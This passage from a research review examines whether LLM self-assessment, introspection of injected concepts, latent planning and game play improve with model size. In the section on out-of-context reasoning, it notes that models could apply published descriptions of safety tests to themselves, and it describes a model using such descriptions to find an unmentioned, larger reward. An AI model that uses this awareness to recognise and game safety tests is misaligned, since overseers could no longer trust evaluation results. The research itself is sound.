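| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

All three observers use their evidence perfectly. The third has the highest AUROC because it makes mistakes only when the evidence is nearly balanced, while most of its right answers have strong support.

To correct for this, researchers calculate meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings they observed. Dividing it by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio:

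M-ratio = meta-d′ ÷ d′

At an AUROC of 0.80, a model that gets 93% of its answers right has an M-ratio of about two-thirds, while one that gets 84% right has an M-ratio of 1. The less accurate model therefore makes better use of the evidence it has. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) warn that such measures depend on how researchers ask for confidence and are hard to apply to open-ended answers.

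### One developer's sweep, up to 52B

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested base models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters. Each was trained on 850 billion tokens, so parameters and compute rise together, as in Pythia.

Larger models were almost always better calibrated on multiple-choice questions. But replacing one of the options with "none of the above" made even the 52B model less accurate and less well calibrated.

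The team then had each model answer a question, showed it the answer, and asked whether the answer was true or false. They used the probability the model gave to "True" as its confidence. On trivia, arithmetic, story completion, maths problems and programming, this self-evaluation mostly improved with model size. Answers that a model rated above 50% were right more often than its answers overall, and the gap grew with size.

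Two biases affect this trend in opposite directions. Larger models were also more accurate, which can raise self-evaluation scores, and the study did not use M-ratios to correct for this. But for models of every size, small models' answers were easier to judge than large models' answers, so large models faced a harder test when judging their own.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. After training on trivia alone, the 52B model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on story completion. Adding story completion and other tasks to the training raised the story completion AUROC to 0.85. Larger models generalized better to new tasks.

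Such predictions could come from a sense of which questions are hard for any model. To check this, the team compared two 12B models, A and B, that had trained on different text. A's average prediction was 46% on trivia questions that only A answered correctly and 41% on those that only B answered correctly. B's average was 48% on the questions that only B answered correctly and 41% on those that only A did. The models therefore had a little information specific to themselves. A larger model could improve its predictions mainly by getting better at judging which questions are hard.

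### Three families, three trends

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 20 recent models on 524 questions in six tasks. In five of the tasks, each model answered a question and then chose to keep or withdraw its answer. The score, called the withdraw delta, is the share of wrong answers the model withdrew minus the share of right answers it withdrew. A model that keeps all its answers, or withdraws them all, scores zero.

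| Model | Calibration task, points | Average of five tasks, points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 80B Instruct | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 21.8 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 11.2 | 31.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 17.1 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 22.4 | 23.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7 | 27.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 18.3 | – |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.3 | 21.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 | 10.9 |

On the calibration task, the score falls with model size in Qwen, rises in GPT-5.4 and stays flat in Gemma. Cacioli concludes that there is no universal scaling trend.

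The Qwen and GPT results are poor evidence about the effect of size. Qwen's largest model, which has the highest five-task average of the three, is a coding model, while the other two are general instruct models. OpenAI does not disclose the sizes of the three GPT-5.4 models or whether they differ in other ways. Gemma 3 provides the cleanest comparison across sizes.

The scores are also very noisy. The calibration task has 90 questions, and each model answered them once. If a model gets 20 wrong and withdraws 30% of those, its score has a 95% margin of error of about ±21 points, and the difference between two such models has a margin of about ±29. None of the three trends on this task is clearly larger than that. Single decisions can also shift the averages. GPT-5.4 mini made only two mistakes on the 60 attention questions, so changing one decision on that task would move its five-task average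 by 10 points.

A model's score also depends on how willing it is to withdraw answers. Suppose one model withdraws 50% of its wrong answers and 16% of its right ones, while a more reluctant model withdraws 16% and 2%. In signal detection terms, both distinguish right from wrong equally well, but they score 34 and 14 points. A change in willingness to withdraw could therefore by itself lower a score as much as Qwen's fell. Cacioli acknowledges that the choice to withdraw may measure response style as much as self-assessment.

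Cacioli also describes the rankings for accuracy and self-assessment as largely inverted, but the correlation between the two across models is 0.16, which is close to zero. In a separate study by Cacioli, the ranking of four open models by M-ratio was the exact reverse of their ranking by accuracy, but this would happen by chance one time in 24. Those models also come from four families and have 7 to 9 billion parameters each, so they provide little information about the effect of size.

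### A plateau in Qwen 2.5

Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, used six sizes of one family's instruct models to study whether a model in a group discussion can keep a right answer when others disagree. Doing this reliably requires the model to recognize when its first answer is right. Hu measured this ability by how well signals such as the probability the model gives to its answer separate right first answers from wrong ones (AUROC).

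In Hu's main results for Qwen 2.5, the 1.5B model is near chance, the 7B scores 0.78, and the 14B, 32B and 72B score between 0.73 and 0.83, apart from a lower score for the 72B on one test. This looks like an ability that appears between 1.5B and 7B and then stops improving. But in another experiment in the same paper, the 1.5B model scores well above chance. The available scores for each test give a different picture:

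| Qwen 2.5 instruct model | ARC Challenge | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 3B | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 7B | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| 72B | 0.81 | 0.67 |

TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the scores for the two smallest models come from 120 questions per test and use the best of three signals, and the 7B model ran in a compressed form. Still, these differences seem unlikely to raise a model's score from chance to 0.72. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, so the jump from chance is doubtful.

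The plateau has more support, since neither test shows a gain from 7B to 72B. However, the 72B model answered about 95% of the ARC questions correctly, leaving only about ten wrong answers in each run of 200, so its AUROC on ARC has a margin of error of roughly ±0.1 even when averaged over three runs.

AUROC could also stay flat while larger models get worse at using their evidence. An ideal observer with 95% accuracy would have an AUROC of about 0.9 under the two-option calculation above. This comparison is rough because ARC questions usually have four options, and checking for a decline would require M-ratios at each model size.

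Training compute may help to reconcile the plateau with the earlier improvement:

Kadavath and colleagues' 52B model: 6 × (52 × 10⁹) × (850 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.7 × 10²³ operations

Qwen 2.5 1.5B: 6 × (1.5 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.6 × 10²³ operations

The largest model in the 2022 sweep used less than twice as much compute as Qwen 2.5 1.5B and about a third as much as Qwen 2.5 7B. Self-assessment might improve up to about that much compute and then level off, but the two families also differ in data, post-training and tests.

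### Effects of post-training

Differences between variants of a model can be larger than differences between sizes. In Cacioli's study, the instruct variant of Qwen3 80B averaged 29.5 points and the reasoning variant averaged 1.5. The reasoning variant kept nearly all of its answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, withdrew more than 90% of its answers, although almost all of them were right.

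Hu found an AUROC of 0.64 on ARC for a 7B Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, well below the 0.89 for the ordinary 7B instruct model. According to Liu and colleagues, Sha et al. found that long reasoning can worsen self-assessment even as it improves answers, and that distilling large models' reasoning into small ones also harms self-assessment. If only the small models in a size comparison are distilled, the training method could therefore make self-assessment seem to improve with size.

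Some of the damage from post-training may be superficial. Kadavath and colleagues found that training on human feedback left their models badly calibrated, but a single adjustment that made all the probabilities less extreme mostly fixed this on three tests.

### Uncertainty over a whole text

Cao and colleagues measured entropy calibration, which applies a similar idea to long texts by comparing a model's uncertainty while writing with its error on human text. Calibration improved slowly with model size on ordinary text but faster on code, where a tenfold increase in size cut the calibration error by more than half in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.

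They explain the difference with a simple theory. Suppose a model goes off track whenever it writes a word that it saw only once in training. If the frequency of a word falls with its rank r as 1/r^α, the chance of writing such a word changes with the number of training examples, m, as:

m^(1/α − 1)

For ordinary text, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0 and more data hardly helps. For code, α is about 1.5 and the exponent is about −0.33. At −0.10, a typical exponent for text in the reported results, cutting error tenfold would take ten billion times as much data.

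Because only Pythia's training details were public, the team could not separate the effects of model size and training data. Their measure also covers only the stability of long texts, so it doesn't show whether a model can judge a particular answer.

### Using facts learned in training

A model may learn from its training text that a certain company's chatbot always answers in German. If a user then asks how that chatbot would reply, without mentioning German, the model has to recall the fact and act on it. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland et al., 2023) calls this out-of-context reasoning and studies it as a possible component of situational awareness, because a model could use the same skill to apply published descriptions of safety tests to its own situation.

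Researchers trained base models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. For example, Pangolin answers in German, and another chatbot replies to a country's name with its calling code. The training text included no examples of replies from these seven chatbots. The researchers then asked the models to respond as each chatbot, without letting them reason in writing first.

Training on one description of each chatbot, repeated 300 times, had almost no effect. GPT-3 175B scored at most 6%, compared with 2% before the training. It scored 17% when trained on 300 different paraphrases of each description instead. When the training also included examples of other chatbots following their descriptions, accuracy rose with model size across four GPT-3 models and two LLaMA models.

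Given enough training data, the smallest models could recall the descriptions as well as the largest ones, but they were worse at acting on them. Small models also did worse when the prompt itself described the task, so the improvement with size reflects both better out-of-context reasoning and greater general competence, such as better German.

A harder version gave only the company's name, so the model had to combine two facts: which chatbot the company makes and what that chatbot does. LLaMA 13B scored highest, at 9%, beating the much larger GPT-3 175B. As in other cross-family comparisons, parameter count did not predict which model did better.

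In another experiment, the skill changed what a model learned to do. LLaMA 7B received a reward for writing positive film reviews and a much larger one, which the prompt did not mention, for answering in German. Models that had read descriptions of Pangolin soon answered in German 88% of the time. Models that had not read them never discovered the larger reward.

The chatbots were fictional characters that the models imitated, so these experiments test a component of self-knowledge. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reviews several later studies that tested models' knowledge of themselves more directly. Betley et al. trained models to show a particular tendency, such as making risky choices, and found that the models could describe it when asked. Binder et al. found that a model can predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained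 on records of that behaviour. This comparison addresses the problem Kadavath and colleagues had with question difficulty, since the second model can also learn general patterns. However, Song et al. found that some smaller models failed to introspect on their knowledge of language. None of these findings shows how the ability changes when size alone changes.

### Reporting an injected concept

A model can describe its thoughts fluently because its training text contains many such descriptions. To test whether a report reflects anything inside the model, researchers need to know the model's internal state in advance. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) knows the state because he creates it, using a method called concept injection.

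To make a vector that represents a concept such as bread, Lindsey records a model's activations when it is asked about bread and subtracts its average activations for other words. Lindsey then adds this vector to the model's activations while asking whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. A trial counts as a success only if the model reports an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then names the concept. Otherwise the model could infer the injection from having already written about bread.

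Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported an injected thought. Injections did not make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions. With only 50 concepts, the 20% figure has a margin of error of about ±11 points, which does not account for the selection of the best layer and strength.

Lindsey compared nine released Claude models. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable, did best, but among the others success was not closely related to capability. Anthropic does not disclose the models' sizes, and training differs between versions. Post-training mattered, because none of the base models tested did better than expected from their rate of false alarms. Some variants with the same pretraining but fewer refusals also performed quite differently from the released models.

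### Does the model know what it detected?

Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection when there was none. When there was an injection, Qwen detected it in up to 54% of coherent answers, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. Llama's highest rates were 32% for detecting the injection and 13% for naming the concept. Llama used nearly eight times as much training compute as Qwen, by the 6ND formula.

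They argue that the models detect that something is unusual without knowing what it is. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. If it had partial access to the content, its wrong guesses should have been related to the injected concept. Correct guesses also came later in the answer than wrong ones. When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, the model detected injections about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the middle or later layers. The continuing injection had probably been pushing the model towards the word.

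A general tendency to say yes explains part, but not all, of Qwen's apparent ability to detect injected thoughts. At many layers, Qwen was just as likely to say yes when asked whether another model had received an injection. At one of the layers where it did distinguish between the two questions, it still said yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands. But at such layers, it said yes more often when asked about its own injected thoughts than to any of these control questions.

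*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that some of the content is available. The researchers injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during an earlier part of a conversation and removed it before asking whether there had been an injection. The model almost always denied any injection in its final output, but its middle layers favoured "yes". When the researchers added an explanation of how a model might access its earlier states, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without.

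They also asked the model to choose the injected concept from a list of nine. Perfect identification would provide log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits of information, and the best prompt gave 1.66 bits. The model identified programming almost every time but never cats or bread, a result that random noise could not produce. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection may make the related word more probable without the model recognising the injection. Both teams could be right, since information about a concept can remain in the activations without being part of what the model detects.

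The same study comes closest to comparing two sizes in one family. With the same explanatory text, Qwen2.5-72B averaged 88.6% accuracy across trials with and without injections, compared with 69.6% for the 32B model. But the 32B is a coding model and the 72B is a general one. The 32B model's accuracy also varied from 50% to 84% depending on the prompt, a wider range than the gap between the two models. The text that helped Qwen lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%. None of the three injection studies includes a series of models that differ only in size.

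### Is self-knowledge one ability?

If self-knowledge were one ability, models that did well on one test of it should do well on others. Cacioli's sixth task let models ask for a hint or decline a question before answering. Across 20 models, the share of questions a model answered directly correlated only 0.17 with its average withdraw delta on the other tasks. The 95% interval runs from −0.29 to 0.57, so a moderate relationship is still possible.

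Scores also vary widely between tasks, but some of this variation comes from small samples. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 8 points on a learning task and 93 on comparing quantities, but the second score is based on only two wrong answers, both of which the model withdrew.

The injection experiments give clearer reasons to treat the abilities as separate. Lederman and Mahowald could change how often a model named a concept while hardly changing how often it detected one. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that prompts that helped the 32B model detect injections also helped it identify concepts (r = 0.68), but the correlation was weak in both larger models. In Opus 4.1, Lindsey found that two kinds of introspection worked best at the same layer, while a third, recognising words that someone else had inserted into the model's response, depended on an earlier layer.

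It is therefore safer to treat self-knowledge as several abilities, each with its own relationship to size. The evidence that larger models do better is strongest for self-assessment at low levels of compute and for out-of-context reasoning in older models. There is too little controlled evidence to estimate how the ability to report internal states changes with size.

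## Does planning and strategic play improve with size?

Larger models in a family are better at some kinds of planning, such as choosing words to fit a later word or predicting what a single action will change. Size makes much less difference to planning many steps ahead without writing the steps out, or to working out which situations a plan could reach. In games, the effect of size depends on the game, the model family, and whether playing well means winning more or playing more like people.

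### Writing "an" because "accountant" comes next

A language model writes one token at a time, so in "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant" it must write "an" before "accountant". If it reliably picks the right article, information about the noun must already be affecting its choice. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used sentences like this to study five Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 14B parameters, in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*.

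Their definition of latent planning has two parts. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words in between so that the later word fits. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas". If blocking that representation stops it from writing "Austin", it has planned forward. But it would write "is" whatever the capital was, so it has not planned backward. Choosing "an" because "accountant" will follow requires both kinds of planning.

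The test has 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, of which 105 call for "an". A model that always wrote "a" would get 77% right, so Hanna and Ameisen scored the two articles separately. All five models got more than 80% of the "a" sentences right. On the "an" sentences, the 0.6B and 1.7B models always chose "a", the 4B and 8B models did progressively better, and only the 14B model got more than 80% right.

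The size at which models succeed depends on the task and isn't always 14B. In another test, models had to continue "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is", because one dog remains. The two smallest models failed, the 4B model scored just below chance, and the 8B and larger models were always right. The small models could do the subtraction, since they wrote "1 dog" even after "are". In Spanish, where the models had to choose between "el" and "la", no model of any size got more than 60% of the "la" sentences right.

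Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to investigate what produces these scores. Transcoders are auxiliary networks that re-express part of each layer's computation as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. In the 14B model, a feature for "accountant" is active at the word "is", just before the article, and activates other features that favour "an".

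The 4B and 8B models have planning features too, but far fewer are active in the "an" sentences they get wrong than in those they get right. The two smallest models rarely have any active, while the 14B model has many active in both cases. When the researchers multiplied these features by five in sentences a model had got wrong, the probability of "an" rose sharply, including in the 4B and 8B models. Setting them to zero in sentences a model had got right lowered that probability. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help.

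A pass-or-fail score can therefore jump even when the planning signal grows steadily, as can happen with any thresholded metric. Suppose that, without planning, a model would give "a" four times the probability of "an". If its planning features double the odds of "an", "a" remains twice as likely and the model fails, but if they multiply the odds by five, "an" becomes more likely and the model passes.

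The "accountant" feature may instead make "an" more likely directly. But when Hanna and Ameisen boosted the planning features and froze all the others, the effect became much weaker, so most of it seems to pass through the features for the article. Another possible explanation is that models treat "an accountant" as a single unit. This is less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where the same pattern appeared.

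This is one of the better sweeps for evidence about size. All five models had the same amount of pretraining text, and Alibaba distilled all of them in post-training, so the change of method between 14B and 32B does not affect the comparison. From 1.7B up, the base models were slightly better at "an" than the instruct models, so post-training did not create that ability. But in the "is"/"are" test, only instruct models scored high on "is". Compute still rises with parameter count, and there is only one training run per size.

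The researchers also tried Chinese, in which a noun needs a matching measure word, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". They replaced the planning features of one sentence with those of another and checked whether the measure word changed to match. The success rate rose with model size, from about 20% to 52%, but this test used only ten sentences.

### Do models plan a whole line of verse?

An article comes just before its noun, so these tests require very little foresight. Rhyming couplets test planning over a longer distance. Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A representation of "rabbit" was active before the second line began, and suppressing that representation changed both the rhyming word and the words leading up to it.

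Hanna and Ameisen found little planning of this kind in Qwen3. Given 985 opening lines, the 14B model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, and smaller models did worse. The larger models wrote most of the second line without preparing for the rhyme. Near the end of that line, features that signal a line ending directed the model's attention back to the first line, which provided the sound to rhyme with.

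To test this, the researchers weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different one. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The researchers also removed the last word from the second lines and had the steered models fill it in. If a model had prepared for the new rhyme, its new wording should have made that rhyme more likely than the original wording did, but it made almost no difference.

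The larger models showed hints of more local planning. Some had a feature for a specific word, such as "night", that was active shortly before the word appeared. Strengthening such features in ordinary stories sometimes produced a fitting phrase, such as "in the night" or "had a recurring dream". Even in the 14B model, only about 10% of attempts produced coherent text that contained the word and was adapted to fit it.

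Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reported more positive results in *What's the plan?*. They tested 23 models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 series, ranging from 1B to 32B parameters, and found signs of both forward and backward planning in all of them. To test for backward planning, they deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to complete the rest. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the wording of the second line must have pointed towards it.

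Maar and colleagues' test is more sensitive than Hanna and Ameisen's. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the model still had the first line and was strongly pushed towards the new rhyme, which could hide a small contribution from the wording. In Maar and colleagues' test, the wording was the only clue, so even slight preparation would show. Both results are compatible with weak backward planning.

Maar and colleagues also found that larger models generally rhymed and planned better, and that instruct models did better than base ones. Steering at the line break between the two lines had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, but steering a model towards a different answer to a question changed its use of "a" and "an" in every model tested, even at 1B. The two studies agree that planning gets stronger with size, but they don't agree on the size at which it begins.

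### Predictable answers are not always planned

An earlier study, *Emergent Response Planning in LLM* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), used a weaker criterion for planning. It trained probes on a model's activations at the end of a prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict features of the coming answer, such as its length, the number of steps in a solution, and which animal would appear in a story. The probes did clearly better than chance.

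They then compared sizes in four families of instruct models: Llama 2 (7B, 13B and 70B), Llama 3 (8B and 70B), Qwen2 (7B and 72B) and Qwen 2.5 (1.5B, 32B and 72B). Within each family, the probes worked better on larger models. But the families did not share a trend, so a model from one family could be more predictable than a larger model from another. Two of the four families have only two sizes, which is enough to show the direction of a trend but not its shape.

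The size effect could also arise because larger models give more regular answers to the same kinds of prompt. Each probe predicts the answers of its own model, so the task differs between models, and more regular answers would be easier to predict even if larger models plan no more than small ones do.

Hanna and Ameisen object that information a probe can read is not necessarily a plan. A model writing 0, 2, 4, 6 produces very predictable numbers, but it needs only to add two each time. They repeated the animal test with pairs of prompts that led to different animals, and copied the activations at the end of one prompt into the other, at every layer. If those activations held the plan, the animal should have changed to match. The animal changed to match in fewer than 10% of cases for every model tested, and in most cases it stayed the same.

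The experiment shows that the information the probe read at the end of the prompt mostly did not determine the animal. The model may still have had a plan, because it could draw on earlier parts of the prompt. But the stories gave little sign of preparation, since "a small, curious" could introduce a fox or almost any other animal. The probes in this replication also did not improve steadily with size. They worked fairly well on Qwen3 8B and 32B but less well on the 14B model. Dong and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that answers become more predictable with size within some families, but weaker evidence that planning improves.

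### How many steps can a model plan without writing?

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured planning without written steps, using a puzzle that rules out shortcuts. Several roads lead out of a central town, each passing through the same number of other towns. The model gets a jumbled list of which towns are neighbours and the name of the town at the end of one road. It must name the first town on the way there from the centre. Nothing near the centre distinguishes the roads, so the model has to trace a whole route internally before it writes its answer.

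The researchers trained models on puzzles of one length at a time, giving them only the correct final answer. They counted a length as solved if a model did detectably better than guessing.

| Model | Longest route learned, in steps |
|---|---|
| Small network trained from scratch (1.6 million parameters) | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 and Qwen3, 7B to 32B, and GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 4 or 5 |
| GPT-5.4, shown examples but not fine-tuned | 7 |

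The 32B models have about 20,000 times as many parameters as the small network but gained at most two steps. They did become much better at handling many roads at once. GPT-5.4 did better still, but OpenAI does not disclose its size, and the researchers used a different method because they could not fine-tune it.

This limit is on what models discover in training, not on what their networks can carry out. Models trained on five-step routes could solve routes of up to eight steps, although models trained on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small networks learned to look at least 15 steps ahead when their training mixed easy puzzles with hard ones. The choice of training examples therefore mattered more than a huge increase in size, which is evidence against the claim that planning many steps ahead without writing them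 out requires a large model.

The limit disappeared when fine-tuned models were allowed to trace the route in text. They solved 20-step puzzles, the longest tested, after only 20 training updates. Each written step becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can repeat a simple operation many times instead of fitting every repetition into one pass through its layers.

### Training compute and compute spent while answering

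Written reasoning adds a second kind of compute. A model uses about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so the compute spent on an answer is roughly:

2 × parameters × tokens written

A 9B model that reasons for 3,000 tokens uses about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations. A 27B model that answers in 100 tokens uses about 5.4 × 10¹², a tenth as much. If the smaller model wins, the extra compute it used to answer could be the reason, so the result doesn't show that training compute is unimportant.

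In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five sizes of Qwen3.5 from 0.8B to 27B, along with Qwen3.8 27B, three Gemma 4 models and two sizes of IBM's Granite 3.3. Each model answered planning questions both directly and with written reasoning. Most also used a scratchpad, a set of files where the model records the states it has explored and the dead ends it has found.

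The test, ACPBench Hard, has 1,040 questions of eight kinds. If a robot had to carry boxes through a building with locked doors, some questions would ask which actions are possible now, what an action would change, or whether a given plan works. Others would ask whether a situation could ever occur, or what must happen in every successful plan, such as picking up a key.

From the pattern of right and wrong answers, Huang and colleagues infer two abilities. Operational reasoning is the ability to work out what actions do, and structural enumeration is the ability to survey everything that could be reached. They estimate the chance of a right answer as:

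p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are how much of each the question demands, and σ converts the difference between each ability and its demand into a probability. The two probabilities are multiplied, so strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other.

The researchers then estimated how each ability changes with size and with the method of answering:

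| Change | Operational reasoning | Structural enumeration |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model (per unit of log size) | +4.34 | +0.07 |
| Written reasoning instead of a direct answer | +1.81 | −0.39 |
| Scratchpad instead of a direct answer | +1.97 | −1.19 |

Training compute and answering compute both help with operational reasoning, but neither does much for structural enumeration. The comparison between direct and reasoned answers uses the same trained model, so training compute can't explain the gain. However, the examples in the prompt also changed, which may explain part of the gain. The size comparison mixes the two kinds of compute, since a larger model also uses more compute for every token it writes. More answering compute did not always help. The scratchpad did not improve overall accuracy over ordinary written reasoning in seven of the eight models where it worked properly.

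Size barely improves the estimated structural ability, but raw scores can still rise. If a question requires both abilities and a model has a 50% chance of getting the operational part right and a 30% chance of getting the structural part right, it will answer correctly 15% of the time. Raising the operational chance to 95% nearly doubles the score, to 28.5%, with no structural improvement. Something like this may explain why Qwen3.5 27B, with written reasoning, got 57% of the questions about reachable situations right, when the average across models was about 29%.

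The case for two abilities is weaker than the study suggests. It rests partly on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises a statistical model for each extra parameter, more heavily as the number of observations grows. The published values imply that the researchers set the number of observations at nine, although every language model answered 1,040 questions. With ten or more observations, the BIC would favour a single ability. The two-ability model does better at predicting answers left out of the fitting, but only by 86.1% to 84.7%.

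Experiments that supplied the missing information give better support. When the researchers gave Qwen3.5 27B a correct list of every reachable state, its accuracy on those questions rose from 57% to 70%. Its estimated structural ability also rose, while its operational ability did not change measurably. When the model had to write a program to produce the list, accuracy fell to 35%, mainly because it encoded the puzzle incorrectly. Whenever the program produced a correct list, the model's final answer was right.

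The largest model in the study has 27 billion parameters, so structural enumeration might improve in larger models. One structural task was so hard that models averaged 3%, which makes any trend difficult to see.

### The 11–20 game

In a game, the value of a plan depends on what the other players do. The 11–20 money request game reduces this dependence to a single choice. Two players each ask for a whole number of points from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one point less than the other gets 20 extra points.

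Asking for 20 is safe, but someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 should ask for 19, which pays 39. Someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. A lower request can therefore indicate more steps of reasoning about the other player. In Arad and Rubinstein's 2012 experiment, people most often asked for 17.

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) had models play the 11–20 game and several others against copies of themselves. The score for the 11–20 game is the average distance a model's requests would have to move to match people's, divided by nine, the width of the range, so 0 is a perfect match. The table also gives the share of their points that the models contributed in a public-goods game.

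| Player | Distance from people, 11–20 game | Contribution in round 1, % | Contribution in round 10, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.637 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.576 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.218 | 50 | 50 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.062 | 15 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.166 | 40 | 48 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.224 | 57 | 79 |
| People | 0 | 50 | 15 |

In Qwen3, each increase in model size brings play closer to that of people. The 4B model's requests differ from people's by 5.7 points on average. Since most people ask for 17 or 18 and the maximum is 20, the model must usually have asked for about 11 or 12. The 32B model's requests differ by about half a point. In Qwen 2.5, however, the larger model is further from people than the smaller one. Its score is the same as if it had asked for 19 every time.

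Similarity to human play is a poor measure of strategic skill in this game. Against an opponent who always asks for 12, the best request is 11, which earns 31 points, so a model that makes very low requests can be playing well when its opponent is a copy of itself.

Another benchmark is the game's equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Every request that a player uses must then pay the same on average. Asking for 20 always pays 20. Asking for 19 pays 19 plus 20 times the chance that the other player asks for 20, so that chance must be 1 in 20. The same reasoning gives chances of 10% for 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17 and 25% each for 16 and 15. This mixture is about 0.10 away from human play in Arad and Rubinstein's data, further than Qwen3 32B is. If skill were judged by closeness to human play, a player who followed the equilibrium perfectly would therefore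 seem less skilled than the 32B model.

The Qwen3 trend could have causes other than size. Alibaba post-trained the 32B model differently from the smaller ones, and a larger model may have learned more of the published research on the game. Another of Bin Tareaf's experiments gives reason to suspect recall. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. People often reject offers below about a third. When Qwen3 32B could get a guaranteed 40 points by rejecting, it still accepted offers of 33 and 37, as if applying the human threshold to a game with different payoffs.

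The only model to set its threshold correctly was a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model in the study. Bin Tareaf had switched off the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode, so the 7B model had an advantage in the compute it used to answer as well as in its training.

### Contributing to a common pot

In the public-goods game, four players receive 20 points in each of ten rounds and decide how much to put into a common pot. Each point contributed returns 0.4 points to every player, so the group receives 1.6 points but the contributor gets back only 0.4. People typically start by contributing about half their points and give less as the game goes on.

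Contributions fall with model size in Qwen3 but rise from 7B to 14B in Qwen 2.5, although two sizes are weak evidence of a trend. Qwen3 models don't become steadily more human-like with size, since the 14B model matches people's first-round contributions but the 32B model gives much less.

Which model plays best depends on the goal. In a single round, a selfish player does best by contributing nothing, and Qwen3 32B comes closest to doing this. But four players who contribute everything earn 32 points each per round, while four who contribute nothing earn 20. The 4B models therefore end up with more points than the 32B models.

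Prompt wording can matter as much as model size. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, reversing the order in which the two actions were listed cut Qwen3 14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points, and asking Qwen3 8B to reason step by step cut its cooperation by 99 points.

### Games with a winner

Results against an opponent measure skill more directly. *SAGE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models from 1.7B to 32B in three games with hidden information: Leduc Hold'em (a very small form of poker), Liar's Dice and the bidding game Goofspiel. It compared each plain model with a version that received an equilibrium strategy, an estimate of the opponent's style and suggestions drawn from earlier games.

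The strategic advice improved results at every size. Its benefit seemed to grow with size in Leduc Hold'em, but there was no clear trend in the other two games. These results show how well models use advice, which may differ from how well they find a strategy themselves. Small trends would also be hard to detect. In the main experiment, each method played 360 rounds of each game, so the average payoff in Liar's Dice has a margin of error of about ±0.10, compared with a payoff of 0.22 for the plain model.

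*Can LLMs Play Ô Ăn Quan?* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) tested Llama models on a Vietnamese board game in which players spread tokens around a board and capture them. Llama 3.1 8B won 38% of its games against Llama 3.3 70B, a second copy of the 70B model won 34%, and Llama 3.2 3B won 24%. Each pairing played only about 50 games, which gives each figure a margin of error of 12 to 13 points, so the order is uncertain. An AI classifier labelled 23% of the 3B model's reasoning as long-term strategy, compared with 58% for the 8B model and 65% for the 70B model. The larger models' reasoning was therefore rated more strategic, but they did not clearly win more games. Size is also not the only difference between the three models, because they come from different Llama versions and Meta made the 3B model by pruning and distillation.

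### New games and larger thinking budgets

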